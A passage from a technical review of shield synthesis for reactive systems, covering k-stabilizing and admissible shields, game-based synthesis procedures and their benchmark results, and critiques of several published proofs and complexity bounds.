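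The deletion also prevents the shield from ending recovery too early. Once the shield has lowered d from 2 to 1, it must copy the next correct output. The safety game has already removed the option to lower d wherever the shield might then be unable to copy that output.

On the reduced graph, the accepting states are those with d at most 1, so the shield wins if recovery is over infinitely often. Humphrey and colleagues solve this Büchi game with a procedure from Faella:

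1. Compute the winning region and a winning strategy for it.
2. Inside the winning region, delete every shield move that this strategy does not use.
3. Treat the opponent's moves as if the shield chose them too, and solve the game again. Use the result outside the winning region.

Faella proves that the procedure gives an admissible strategy, in the win-or-lose sense, for Büchi games and several other kinds of game. Apart from constant factors, the procedure requires no more computation than finding an ordinary winning strategy.

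The procedure needs two repairs to meet the definition of an admissible shield. The first concerns repeated errors. Each error sets d to 2, so if a design errs at every step, d stays at 2 and no shield can win. At the highway crossing, the controller can emit gg, which is always wrong, at every step, so the winning region of the published game is empty even though a 1-stabilizing shield exists. The 2015 test avoided this problem by making the fail-safe state accepting. The 2016 definitions avoid it by considering only correct continuations after an error. A program could follow these definitions by ignoring further errors during recovery when it solves the Büchi game. If such an error does occur, the shield can choose the correction that leads to the state with the best prospects.

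The other repair is to the third step, where the program has to pick the best output for each combination of state and opponent's move. Solving a game in which the shield chooses both the input and the output gives only one of each per state, but a real shield needs an output for every input that may arrive. This problem doesn't arise in Faella's games because the players take turns in separate states, so the state in which the shield moves already records the opponent's move.

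### A small example

As an example, take a reduced graph with four states, P, Q, R and S. The shield is still deviating in P, Q and S. Recovery is over in R, which is the only accepting state. The opponent's move is either helpful or unhelpful, and the shield answers with output a or b. All the moves shown are safe.

| State | Opponent's move | a leads to | b leads to | Shield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
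| R | either | R | R | either |
| P | either | R | Q | a |
| Q | helpful | R | S | a |
| Q | unhelpful | Q | S | a |
| S | helpful | S | Q | b |
| S | unhelpful | S | S | either |

Solving the Büchi game gives R the attractor number 0 and P the number 1, because output a leads from P to R whatever the opponent does. Q and S get no number, because an opponent who never helps can keep the play in these two states forever. The winning region is {R, P}.

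The program now fixes output a in P and deletes output b. Without this deletion, the next computation could select b, because a helpful move in Q would still lead to R. The shield would then lose its guarantee and depend on that move.

Q gets number 1 and S gets number 2. These are the numbers of steps to recovery if the shield could also choose the opponent's moves, so that the opponent helped at every step. The shield then chooses the output that leads to the state with the lowest number. In Q, after an unhelpful move by the opponent, it chooses a and stays in Q, because b would lead to S, which is one step further from recovery.

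### Does the procedure give the fastest recovery?

Humphrey and colleagues argue that the computed strategy is admissible because it is both winning and cooperatively winning. They cite Faella, but his theorem is about whether a strategy wins, and they define dominance by how quickly the shield recovers. In their proof that the shield recovers as soon as possible, they add that winning strategies for Büchi games are "subgame optimal". Könighofer and colleagues repeated that argument in 2017.

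But a winning strategy can be slow. Suppose a shield can choose among four corrections that lead to separate parts of the graph, with the following numbers of steps to recovery.

| Correction | If the opponent helps | If the opponent does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | never |
| D | 4 | 4 |

A, B and D are all winning and cooperatively winning, so Faella's theorem accepts any of them. But D is always slower than A, so A dominates it in speed. To exclude D, the program has to use the attractor numbers to choose a move with the lowest worst case. The standard algorithm already computes these numbers, and both papers note that they correspond to the shortest guaranteed recovery. The result about speed therefore depends on how the solver extracts its strategy, since an arbitrary winning strategy could choose D.

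Even the attractor numbers do not determine dominance. A and B both guarantee recovery within three steps, so the solver may choose either, but B dominates A because it can also recover in two. If the solver chooses A, the procedure deletes B before the cooperative computation begins. The resulting shield meets the definition of an admissible shield, which requires only the smallest guaranteed k, but its strategy is not admissible by the paper's definition of dominance.

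Correction C shows the opposite mismatch. No other correction dominates it in speed, because none is as fast when the opponent helps. If shields were judged by dominance in speed, a shield could therefore choose C and give up a guaranteed recovery for the chance of a faster one. An admissible shield cannot do this, because by definition it must guarantee recovery wherever a guarantee exists.

Brenguier and colleagues study dominance in games with numerical payoffs, where the same tension appears. They define three values for each point in a play: the best payoff a player can guarantee, the best payoff possible with help, and the best payoff possible with help while still guaranteeing the first. If faster recovery earns a higher payoff, the last value selects B. A program could make this choice by keeping every move with the lowest worst case, instead of just one, and then picking the one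 that does best with help. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a related tie-break for decision problems whose probabilities are known only within certain limits. It first finds the policies with the best worst case, then uses dominance to choose among them.

The attractor numbers matter just as much outside the winning region. If one correction could lead to recovery in two steps and another in ten, neither necessarily dominates the other, because an opponent may help only after the slower one. The admissible shield must still choose the two-step correction, which it can identify only by counting steps.

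### Maps with 8, 15 and 31 waypoints

Humphrey and colleagues tested the procedure on three versions of the drone mission. The smallest map keeps eight of the original 15 waypoints, and the largest has 31 and is essentially two copies of the original. The table shows eight of the 20 runs. "Steps with help" is the fewest steps in which the shield can recover if the design cooperates, presumably from the worst situation.

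| Waypoints | Rules | Automaton states | Steps with help | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | connections | 9 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 8 | connections, adversary's path, one sensor | 55 | 4 | 17 |
| 15 | connections | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 15 | connections, communication, restricted zone, adversary's path | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 15 | connections, communication, restricted zone, one sensor | 100 | 6 | 307 |
| 15 | connections, low battery | 115 | 7 | 690 |
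| 31 | connections | 32 | 6 | 122 |
| 31 | connections, communication, restricted zone, adversary's path | 38 | 6 | 238 |

Rules with deadlines require the most computation, as they did with the 2015 tool. On the original map, adding the battery rule to the rule about connections raises the number of automaton states from 16 to 115 and the computation time from 12 seconds to 690. The automaton must track both the drone's position and how many steps remain before the drone must return to loc14.

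The number of output signals also affects computation time. An eight-waypoint specification with 32 states took 7 seconds, while the 31-waypoint specification with the same number of states took 122 seconds. Identifying a waypoint takes three bits in the first and five in the second, so both the design and the shield have more possible outputs at each step in the second.

Humphrey and colleagues state a running time of order 2^|Q| for an automaton with |Q| states, but their own figures give a larger bound. They allow about 4 · |Q| · 2^|Q| game states, and as many edges as the square of that number. The time to solve a Büchi game grows with the product of states and edges, so the worst case is of order |Q|³ · 8^|Q|. In practice, the tool takes far less time than this bound allows. It finished in under 12 minutes on an automaton with 115 states, so it can have built only a tiny fraction of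 that automaton's roughly 4 × 10³⁴ sets of states.

Each of the 20 runs includes at most four of the mission's six rules, and the battery rule appears only with the rule about connections. The runs show that synthesis is practical for substantial parts of a specification that has no k-stabilizing shield, but not how long synthesis would take for the complete specification.

The figures from 3 to 7 steps are best cases, in which every command during recovery happens to suit the shield, so a drone could be off course for longer. Doubling the map raises the figure for the connection rule only from 5 to 6, but a planner on the larger map might also have many more ways to issue commands that delay recovery. Measuring how long a drone would actually be off course would require running the shield with real or simulated operators and counting the deviations, and the paper reports no such test.

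### The best future and the likely future

The method's main weakness is that it ignores how likely a recovery is, as the example of the drone's planner flying a steady patrol already showed. Suppose a shield can choose between two corrections. After the first, the shield recovers as soon as the design emits one particular output, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at each step. After the second, recovery needs two helpful outputs, but each step has a 99% chance of producing one. The first correction has number 1 and the second has number 2, so the shield chooses the first. It then deviates for 1,000 steps on average, when the second correction would have let it recover in about two.

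Using dominance instead of the numbers would not help, because neither correction dominates the other. An opponent could be helpful after one and unhelpful after the other. Faella gives an example in which all the strategies are admissible but only one has the best chance of winning against an opponent who moves at random.

Maximising the chance of winning against a random opponent also has faults. In another of Faella's examples, a player can go straight to the goal or take a route on which a random opponent eventually lets the player through. Both routes have a 100% chance of success against random moves, so this criterion ranks them equally, even though a hostile opponent can block the indirect one forever. In a third game, every strategy has a 0% chance of winning against a random opponent, so the criterion ranks trying no higher than giving up, even though a player who keeps trying would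 win if the opponent helped.

Faella suggests forcing a win wherever possible and maximising the probability of winning elsewhere. This compromise would suit shields because it would keep every guaranteed recovery. But maximising the probability requires a model of the design's behaviour, which shield synthesis was meant to work without, and a poor model could make the shield's choices worse. Some later shields do weigh possible futures by cost or probability.

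### Other answers to states that cannot be won

Humphrey and colleagues compare their approach to cooperative synthesis. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) starts from a flaw in ordinary synthesis with assumptions. A system that must meet its guarantees only while its environment meets certain assumptions can succeed by making the environment break them. In the paper's example, a computer repair company promises to deal with broken machines on the assumption that any blocked road to the customer is eventually cleared. The company could satisfy this contract by permanently blocking the road itself.

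Their remedy is a hierarchy of cooperation levels. A system may enforce a property on every run, or only ensure that, from every point in every run, some continuation satisfies the property. Applying these two requirements to the assumptions, the guarantees and combinations of them gives 128 specifications, of which 15 differ in meaning. The synthesis program chooses the highest level the system can achieve. If the environment's behaviour later makes a higher level achievable, the system moves up to it.

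For a shield, the property would be that recovery is over infinitely often. Enforcing this property corresponds to guaranteed recovery, and always leaving a continuation that satisfies it corresponds to collaborative recovery. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer deliberately exclude from their main hierarchy the weaker requirement that at least one good run exist from the start. A system could meet that requirement and then behave arbitrarily as soon as the environment departed from the good run. An admissible shield avoids this problem because it chooses a best move in every state, including states that only an unhelpful design would reach.

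The levels do not depend on the number of steps, so a system that could finish with help in two steps ranks no higher than one that needs ten. The hierarchy also includes levels at which the system cannot enforce correctness, whereas computing a shield starts with ensuring safety and only then takes cooperation into account.

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) returns to defining dominance by winning and losing, and adds assumptions about the environment. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates in environments that satisfy the assumptions. Such a strategy always exists, and if a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy wins.

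The method assigns one of three values to each sequence of past moves. The value is winning if the system can now force success, losing if success is impossible, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the best available value at every point it can reach. The program computes such a strategy by solving several games on the same graph. It uses a winning strategy where one exists and a cooperative one elsewhere, after excluding moves after which the environment could no longer guarantee the assumption. With no assumption, this reduces to Faella's procedure.

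The assumption has to restrict the possible environments and cannot become part of the goal. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with the droid C-3PO, who must load boxes at a space port until someone rescues him. The port dismantles him if he stops while boxes are waiting. Suppose the goal is "if the port follows its rules, C-3PO survives until his rescue". Then no strategy that starts loading dominates a strategy of loading nothing at the first step, because loading nothing does better against an imaginary port that breaks the rules, even though it gets him dismantled at the real port.

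Assumptions could give a shield information about the design, which the 2016 definition has no way to include. On the drone's ring of four waypoints, a designer might assume that the planner eventually names the same waypoint three times in a row. If the other rules allowed the necessary moves, the shield could guarantee that the drone catches up, though not within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee would no longer hold if the planner broke the assumption. The method also ranks strategies only by whether they succeed, so a shield would still need attractor numbers to choose the faster of two recoveries.

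In theory, computing a best-effort strategy takes little more time than ordinary synthesis. For goals in linear temporal logic, both take time doubly exponential in the length of the formulas in the worst case. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that a version specialised for planning also scales well in practice. A planner can therefore return a best-effort strategy where standard synthesis would return nothing. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that if the environment's cooperation makes the goal enforceable during a run, such a strategy enforces it from then on. The admissible shield does the same when a helpful output moves the game from a state like Q into the winning region.

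## The 2017 revision: one construction for both shields

The k-stabilizing shield of 2015 and the admissible shield of 2016 had separate definitions and synthesis procedures. Könighofer and colleagues combined them in a 2017 journal article. Their method builds a single game and solves it in one of two ways, depending on whether a bound on recovery exists. They also redefined the k-step limit to cover errors in quick succession, made fail-safe mode optional and added a way to preserve requirements that something eventually happens.

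### Errors as transmission faults

Könighofer and colleagues assume that the design would have produced a run that obeys the specification, but that faults replaced some of its outputs before they reached the shield. Each replacement must be wrong when it follows the original outputs from the earlier steps. There can be any number of replacements, and E is the set of steps at which they occur.

The shield reads the damaged run. It k-stabilizes that run if its own outputs obey the specification and if, for every step j at which it deviates, there is a step i in E with

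j − i ≤ k

A k-stabilizing shield must do this for every intended run and every set of replacements.

Under the 2015 definition, a second error during recovery could permanently release the shield from its limit. Under the new definition, a second error only restarts the k-step limit. In the earlier example, with k = 5 and one wrong output in 1,000, the 2015 guarantee lasted about 250,000 steps on average. The new guarantee lasts for the whole run, and the shield may deviate only when an error occurred in the same step or the previous four, which is about 0.5% of steps.

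As with a resetting counter, the total amount of deviation has no limit if at least one error arrives every k steps.

The printed inequality is slightly too permissive. It allows k steps after the error, while the accompanying text allows k steps including the error's own. Read literally, it would also permit a deviation that comes before the error, because j − i would be negative. This second slip is harmless because the shield cannot predict an error and must also meet the limit in the run where no further error occurs.

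More seriously, nobody can observe the design's intended output. In the following run at the highway crossing, no emergency vehicle is near and the controller's intended output is green for the highway throughout.

| Step | Intended | Received | Error by the definition | Tracked states afterwards | Error by the monitor | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gr | gr | no | H | no | gr |
| 2 | gr | gg | yes | H and B | yes | rr |
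| 3 | gr | rg | yes | F | no | rg |
| 4 | gr | gr | no | F and B | yes | rr |

At step 3 the violation monitor accepts rg, because rg would be legal if gg should have been rr. It then has to treat gr at step 4 as an error, although gr was the intended output. The shield therefore deviates one step after the last true error. This satisfies the printed inequality with k = 1, but not the stricter version in the text.

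No other shield could do better, because the received outputs fit a second intention equally well, namely gr, rr, rg, rr, with errors at steps 2 and 4. A shield that deviated only at true errors would have to copy rg at step 3 to satisfy the second intention and gr at step 4 to satisfy the first. Copying both would break the rule against direct switches.

The gap can also be longer than one step. Suppose the controller had another command, "hold", which is always legal and leaves the lights as they are. Long series of holds could then separate gg, rg and gr, and the same argument would rule out every finite k. The construction would still produce a shield that changes one output for each error the monitor records. So the k-step guarantee applies to the monitor's errors, which can differ from the true ones.

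*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2019) expresses the k-step limit as a temporal logic formula. The shield may not start deviating while the design meets the requirement, and it must stop within k steps once the design meets the requirement again. The paper describes this as exactly the 2017 shield without fail-safe mode, but the formula detects errors differently. It checks whether the design's outputs satisfy the requirement so far, without computing a winning region or tracking several states. In the example with states r0, r1 and rx, the output o ≠ i leads from r0 to a safe state. So if the shield was not deviating in the previous step, the formula would forbid the correction it has to make, unless the designer had already excluded r1 from the requirement.

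### One game with a recovery flag

The shared construction keeps the sets of tracked states, the deviation monitor, and the copy of the specification that reads the shield's outputs. It replaces the counter with a flag, d, which is up during recovery and down otherwise. An error raises the flag, and an extra shield output, z, lowers it at the next step without an error. As before, the shield may deviate only if the flag is up in the next state.

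Synthesis then proceeds as follows:

1. Solve a safety game in which the shield's own run must stay in the winning region and the shield must copy the design whenever the flag is down.
2. Keep every move that is safe in this game and delete the rest.
3. Treat the remaining graph as a Büchi game whose accepting states are those with the flag down.
4. If the shield can win from the initial state, use a winning strategy, which gives a k-stabilizing shield. Otherwise, use an admissible strategy, computed by Faella's procedure.

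The same game therefore determines which kind of shield is possible. The flag also fixes a defect of the three-valued counter, which made every recovery take at least two steps. The shield can now lower the flag in the step right after an error, so the game can represent a one-step recovery.

The attractor numbers give the length of recovery. In the earlier highway crossing example, the controller emits gg in H and the shield can send either rr or gr.

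If the shield sends rr, it can copy any correct output that comes next and lower the flag immediately, so the resulting game state has attractor number 1. If it sends gr, the controller may continue with rg, which the shield cannot copy. The shield then has to send rr at that step and can follow the controller only at the next one, so this game state has attractor number 2. In the 2015 game for k = 1, sending gr lost. In the Büchi game, both corrections can win as long as the controller makes no further errors, and only the attractor numbers show that rr is better.

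These numbers are minimal because a state has number n only if the opponent can keep the flag up for n − 1 steps whatever the shield does, so no shield can guarantee a faster recovery from that state and still guarantee later recoveries. The number matches k when k includes the step of the error, because the shield may deviate in that step and in the n − 1 steps after it, and it copies the design in the step that lowers the flag. The smallest k for the whole specification is therefore the largest number among the states that can follow an error when the shield always chooses the best correction.

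Könighofer and colleagues state that their procedure finds this smallest k. As with the 2016 procedure, this is true only if the solver uses the attractor numbers to choose its moves.

The published game also has the 2016 problem that no shield can win against a design that errs at every step, even though the new definition lets the shield deviate for as long as errors continue. Counting each new error as a visit to an accepting state would fix this, because the opponent could then prolong recovery only by making more errors. The tool presumably does something similar, since Könighofer and colleagues report k-stabilizing shields without fail-safe mode for six sets of bus rules.

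### The running time

For a specification automaton with |Q| states, the game has at most 4 · |Q| · 2^|Q| states, about as many as the 2016 game, so solving it still takes time of order |Q|³ · 8^|Q| in the worst case.

Könighofer and colleagues print the bound O(|Q|³ · 2^|Q|). The factor |Q|³, which the 2016 bound lacked, is correct, but cubing the number of game states also cubes 2^|Q|, so the exponential factor should be 2^(3|Q|). Each additional automaton state therefore multiplies the worst case by about eight rather than two. For an automaton with 18 states, the corrected bound is larger than the printed one by a factor of 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion.

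The faster algorithm for Büchi games, which takes time quadratic in the number of states, would lower the worst case to the order of |Q|² · 4^|Q|, still above the printed bound. The actual work is far below the worst case, and the tool took only a few minutes for an 18-state set of bus rules.

### The price of fail-safe mode

A designer who expects errors to be rare can add fail-safe mode to either kind of shield. An error that occurs while the flag is set then sends the monitor into a permanent fail-safe state, which counts as accepting. The monitor no longer has to track which states the design might be in after several errors, so the game can be smaller.

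The flag makes fail-safe mode easier to trigger than the 2015 counter did. The flag is always set in the step after an error, so two consecutive errors put the shield in that mode even if it could have recovered from the first one immediately. A 1-stabilizing shield built with the 2015 counter never enters fail-safe mode.

Könighofer and colleagues compared both versions on nine sets of guarantees for the AMBA bus arbiter. For P1 to P6, "steps" is the guaranteed length of recovery. For P7 to P9, where they report only admissible shields, it is the length of recovery when the design helps.

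| Set | Guarantees | Steps, with mode | Seconds, with mode | Steps, without | Seconds, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | G1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| P2 | G1, G2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| P3 | G1, G2, G3 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.26 |
| P4 | G1, G2, G4 | 2 | 7.8 | 2 | 12 |
| P5 | G1, G3, G4 | 2 | 65 | 5 | 117 |
| P6 | G1, G2, G3, G5 | 2 | 242 | 5 | 325 |
| P7 | G1, G2, G4, G5 | 1 | 45 | 2 | 66 |
| P8 | G2, G3, G4 | 2 | 98 | 5 | 129 |
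| P9 | G1, G3, G4, G5 | 2 | 432 | 5 | 786 |

For the six slower sets, synthesis without fail-safe mode took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long. The team concluded that this saving does not justify losing the ability to recover from errors however often they occur.

The recovery lengths are harder to interpret. Without the mode, they are 5 for every set that includes G3, the rule about four-transfer bursts, and 2 for all the others. But P1, P2 and P3 each have a 1-stabilizing shield from 2015 that already handles repeated errors, so the true minimum for these sets is 1.

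The figures with and without fail-safe mode may not be directly comparable. For P1 to P6, the figures with the mode match the 2015 results, including the times, so they probably come from the old search over k. The figures without it may be the largest attractor numbers in the whole game, including states that a well-chosen strategy never reaches. In one such state, the design is idle while the shield's own run is at the start of a burst that needs four ready steps. Those four steps, plus one to end recovery, would give 5.

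One of the tests on common specification patterns was much more demanding than the others. Pattern 6 requires p to occur. Pattern 8 requires that either q never occurs or some q is followed by p. Patterns 9 and 10 both forbid r before p once q has occurred without r, but only pattern 10 also requires p to occur.

| Pattern | Limit in steps | Seconds, with mode | Gates, with mode | Seconds, without | Gates, without |
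|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 256 | 33 | 134 | 39 | 106 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.37 | 349 | 0.58 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 34 | 890 | 38 | 150 |
| 9 | none | 0.05 | 12 | 0.03 | 58 |
| 10 | 12 | 5.4 | 2,901 | 168 | 49,840 |

Leaving out fail-safe mode made the circuit larger in eight of the 15 test cases, smaller in five and left its size unchanged in two. Pattern 10 is the outlier. Without fail-safe mode, its circuit had 17 times as many gates and took 31 times as long to synthesize. After an error in this pattern, the monitor has to track several possible countdowns, and without fail-safe mode each further error can add more.

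Even for pattern 10, a much smaller shield can handle repeated errors. Wu and colleagues ran the 2015 method on the same pattern and limit and obtained a shield with 753 states that could already handle bursts. The figures of 5.4 seconds and 2,901 gates also match the 2015 results, so the smaller circuit probably never needs fail-safe mode either. If so, most of the increase to 49,840 gates comes from the new construction.

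The choice of construction also seems to affect circuit size for G3 alone. After optimization, the 1-stabilizing shield has 4 latches and 77 gates, while the admissible shield has 7 latches and 271 gates. The admissible shield recovers no faster in the worst case, because a 1-stabilizing shield already achieves the minimum.

### Conflicting results for one set of bus rules

Three papers give different results for the guarantees G1, G2, G4 and G5, the set called P7 above.

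| Source | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bloem and colleagues, 2015 | no answer before the time-out | over 3,600 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2016 | a k-stabilizing shield with 101 states | 3,992.9 |
| Könighofer and colleagues, 2017 | no k-stabilizing shield exists, but an admissible one does | 45 |

The 2015 and 2016 results are compatible. Both groups ran the 2015 method on P4, P5 and P6, and Wu and colleagues took 79% to 86% as long as Bloem and colleagues. At that ratio, Bloem and colleagues would have needed roughly 4,700 to 5,000 seconds for P7, well beyond their timeout.

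The 2016 and 2017 results conflict, possibly because they concern different kinds of shield. Wu and colleagues note that their 101-state shield needs at least one more step before it can handle another error, so it relies on fail-safe mode. A specification could have such a shield but none that can recover from errors however often they occur.

This would explain the 2017 result without fail-safe mode, but Könighofer and colleagues report only an admissible shield for the version with that mode too. That version is less strict than the 2015 one, because any error during recovery lifts the shield's limit. A k-stabilizing shield from 2015 should therefore win the new game too.

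The two groups may also have encoded the guarantees differently. Both report a 12-state automaton, but automata of the same size can have different transitions. The similar times for P4, P5 and P6 make a difference in encoding less likely.

The team may also have made the 2017 statement without solving a game. The three sets for which they report that no k-stabilizing shield exists are the same three that timed out in 2015, and they do not explain how they established that none exists. If they solved the Büchi game and the tool was correct, the result is a proof. If they inferred it from the time-outs, the shield of Wu and colleagues is a counterexample.

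The evidence for existence is somewhat stronger, because a model checker can test a 101-state shield against the specification and the k-step limit. Showing that no shield exists would require a winning strategy for the opponent, which the 2017 article does not provide. Pandya and Wakankar also list 3,992.9 seconds for this set, but they copied the figure from Wu and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the result. Wu and colleagues give no results for P8 and P9 to compare with the 2017 ones.

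### Requirements that something eventually happens

Even a shield that recovers in one step can do lasting damage. The arbiter described earlier grants resource 1 infinitely often on its own, but the shielded arbiter does not if the shield replaces every double grant with a grant of resource 2 alone.

Granting resource 1 infinitely often is a liveness property, meaning that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. A shield cannot enforce such a property in the usual way, because it acts only when a violation becomes unavoidable, and a finite run never makes violating a liveness property unavoidable. Könighofer and colleagues instead aim to preserve liveness, which means that if the design satisfies a liveness property without the shield, it must still satisfy it with the shield.

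In the arbiter example, the safety rule allows the shield to grant either resource. A liveness-preserving shield could therefore alternate.

| Request | Arbiter grants | Original shield grants | Alternating shield grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| second | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| third | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| fourth | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each correction still lasts only one step, but the shield now has to store which resource it granted last. This is because a memoryless strategy would choose the same resource each time if every request led to the same game state.

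To find such strategies, Könighofer and colleagues use a Streett game. Its winning condition consists of pairs of state sets, here called a trigger and a target. For each pair, a play that visits the trigger infinitely often must also visit the target infinitely often. The shield game has two pairs:

- **Recovery:** the trigger contains every state, and the target contains the states with the flag down. This is the Büchi condition from before, in a different form.
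- **Liveness:** the trigger occurs infinitely often if the design's outputs satisfy all the listed liveness properties, and the target occurs infinitely often if the shield's outputs do.

For the liveness pair, the game runs the automata for these properties twice, once on the design's outputs and once on the shield's. Counters can reduce several properties to a single event. A counter advances when the first property's good event occurs, then when the second's does, and so on through the list before it starts again. It completes infinitely many rounds exactly when all the good events occur infinitely often. In the example, the arbiter's counter keeps completing rounds, but the original shield loses the game because its counter gets stuck at the grant of resource 1, which never comes.

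A winning strategy gives a liveness-preserving k-stabilizing shield, and an admissible strategy gives the corresponding admissible shield. Recovery still has a bound k because a winning strategy needs only finite memory. The earlier argument about repeated states applies if the state includes the memory contents. This k may be larger than the smallest k possible without the liveness condition, since the shield may have to choose a slower correction to preserve liveness.

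The game is weaker than the definition, which requires the shield to preserve each listed property that the design satisfies. In the game, the liveness pair constrains the shield only if the design satisfies all the listed properties. If a bug made the arbiter stop granting resource 2, the pair's trigger would stop occurring, and the shield could withhold resource 1 as well. A separate pair for each property would correct this but make the game harder to solve. Könighofer and colleagues report no measurements even for the version with two pairs.

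Preserving liveness also puts no limit on delay. The alternating shield halves the number of grants each client receives, and a shield that granted resource 1 once in a million requests would still preserve the property. A shield could also preserve liveness without saving the burst that the bus arbiter lost, as long as later bursts got through. A designer who needs a deadline has to write it as a safety rule, such as "within 256 steps". The shield then enforces the deadline even if the design would have missed it.

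## Other measures of interference, from 2019 on

A k-step limit restricts how long a shield deviates but not how large a penalty each deviation carries. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes this objection to shields that only have to leave correct agents alone. That requirement gives every intervention the same weight, although a designer may want to assign each one a numerical penalty. Researchers have tried several such penalties since 2019, and the choice among them can change which correction a shield should make.

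### The shortest recovery and the cheapest

A motor's controller sets a speed from 0 to 10 at every step. The only input is a temperature alarm. When it sounds, the motor must immediately either stop for one step or run at 6 or less for three steps. A stop during the slow period ends it, and a new alarm restarts the requirement.

In the run below, the controller ignores an alarm at step 1. Two shields correct it differently.

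| Step | Alarm | Controller | Shield that stops | Shield that slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 8 (wrong) | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | no | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | no | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | no | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The violation monitor accepts the controller's output of 8 at step 2, because 8 would be legal if the correct output at step 1 had been a stop. The shield that stops can copy this output, so it recovers in one step, while the shield that slows takes three. A k-stabilizing shield with the smallest possible k therefore stops the motor.

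If the penalty for a correction is the change in speed, stopping has a penalty of 8 and slowing has a total penalty of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Slowing therefore has the lower penalty, even though it takes more steps. A designer could also add a penalty w for each step of deviation, which gives totals of 8 + w for stopping and 6 + 3w for slowing. Stopping has the lower total when w exceeds 1.

The result also depends on what the controller does next. If it speeds up to 10 after the alarm, slowing has a total cost of 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, so a shield that minimizes the worst-case cost would stop. A shield that minimizes the expected cost needs a model of the controller. The encoding matters too if the cost is the number of changed bits. In four-bit binary, 8 is 1000, 0 is 0000 and 6 is 0110, so stopping changes one bit in total and slowing changes nine.

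*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports a related conflict in a cruise-control task, between minimizing interventions and minimizing the task's cost. When the shield rejects an action, it must choose a safe replacement. Compared with choosing at random, choosing to minimize interventions reduced them from 13.50 to 11.43 but raised the task's cost by 3.7%. Choosing to minimize the task's cost lowered it by 5.3% but raised interventions to 17.43.

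### Hard limits and expected deviation

Pandya and Wakankar distinguish what a shield must guarantee from what it should do as well as possible. They specify both in Quantified Discrete Duration Calculus, a logic for describing stretches of a run and counting the steps in them at which a condition holds.

The hard requirement is that the shield's outputs meet the specification and its deviations obey a chosen constraint. The soft requirement is that as many output bits as possible match the design's. For a design with r output bits, the shield maximizes

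E[ Σ (r − d(oₜ, o′ₜ)) ]

Here oₜ and o′ₜ are the outputs of the design and the shield at step t, and d is the number of bits in which they differ. The sum extends H steps ahead, a horizon the user sets. With H = 0, it covers only the current step.

The tool DCSynth first solves the safety game for the hard requirement and keeps every winning move. It then works backwards from the end of the horizon, computes the best expected sum for each state, and deletes the moves that do not achieve it. The user's preference order breaks ties. DCSynth computes the expectation by assuming that all combinations of inputs and design outputs are equally likely.

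Different kinds of shield now differ only in the constraint on deviation. For a k-stabilizing shield, its main part is

□( OK ∧ Dev ⇒ length < k )

OK holds when the design's outputs meet the specification, and Dev holds when the shield deviates. The formula limits the length of every stretch in which both hold at every step. Length is the last step's number minus the first step's number, so a stretch may contain up to k steps. The step where the error occurs does not count, so k = 1 here corresponds to k = 2 in the 2015 definition.

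| Shield | Constraint on deviation |
|---|---|
| Burst-error | none |
| k-shield | at most k deviations in a row |
| k-stabilizing | at most k deviations in a row while the design meets the specification |
| e,d-shield | at most d deviations in any stretch with at most e steps at which the design fails the specification |

The e,d-shield, new in this paper, shares the k-stabilizing shield's rule against starting to deviate while the design meets the specification. The k-shield has no such rule, but it usually doesn't exist, because a design that errs for more than k steps in a row can force the shield to deviate each time.

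Pandya and Wakankar compared the shields on one specification with an input r and outputs p and q. After each r, p must hold until q occurs, and q must occur within five steps. In their example, r means that a drone enters enemy airspace, p that it stays invisible, and q that it reaches its target. They fed the shields random inputs and random design outputs, and computed the long-run share of steps at which each shield copies the design. They also used a model checker to find each shield's longest deviation from the design while the design meets the specification.

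| Shield | Steps copied | Longest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Burst-error, no optimization | 25.0% | unlimited |
| k-stabilizing, k = 1, no optimization | 71.4% | 1 |
| k-stabilizing, k = 3, no optimization | 59.8% | 3 |
| e,d-shield, e = 1, d = 1, no optimization | 75.0% | 0 |
| e,d-shield, e = 1, d = 3, no optimization | 66.1% | 2 |
| All three kinds, optimized, H = 0 | 83.3% | 0 |
| All three kinds, optimized, H = 10 | 85.7% | 0 |

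Without optimization, shields with a looser limit performed worse. A limit of three steps does not penalize a shield for using all three. The unoptimized burst-error shield is not required to follow the design at all, and two random output bits match the design's a quarter of the time.

With optimization, all three kinds produced the same shield for a given horizon. Pandya and Wakankar note that nothing guarantees this in general, so they recommend combining a hard limit with optimization. The test also makes the shields look better than they are, because when the design breaks this specification, the violation can last until the next r, and deviations during that time do not count towards the longest deviation. A design with random outputs also errs far more often than the designs that shields are meant for, so the percentages are a poor guide to normal operation.

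DCSynth produced much smaller burst-error shields than the 2016 tool. For pattern 10 with a limit of 12, its shield has 14 states, the same number as the specification automaton, while the 2016 tool's shield has 27,338. Synthesis took 0.009 seconds instead of 1,414.5, although on different hardware. With no constraint on deviation, the shield needs no violation monitor. It tracks only its own run and picks the legal output with the fewest changed bits. This avoids the computationally demanding subset construction but gives no guarantee about recovery.

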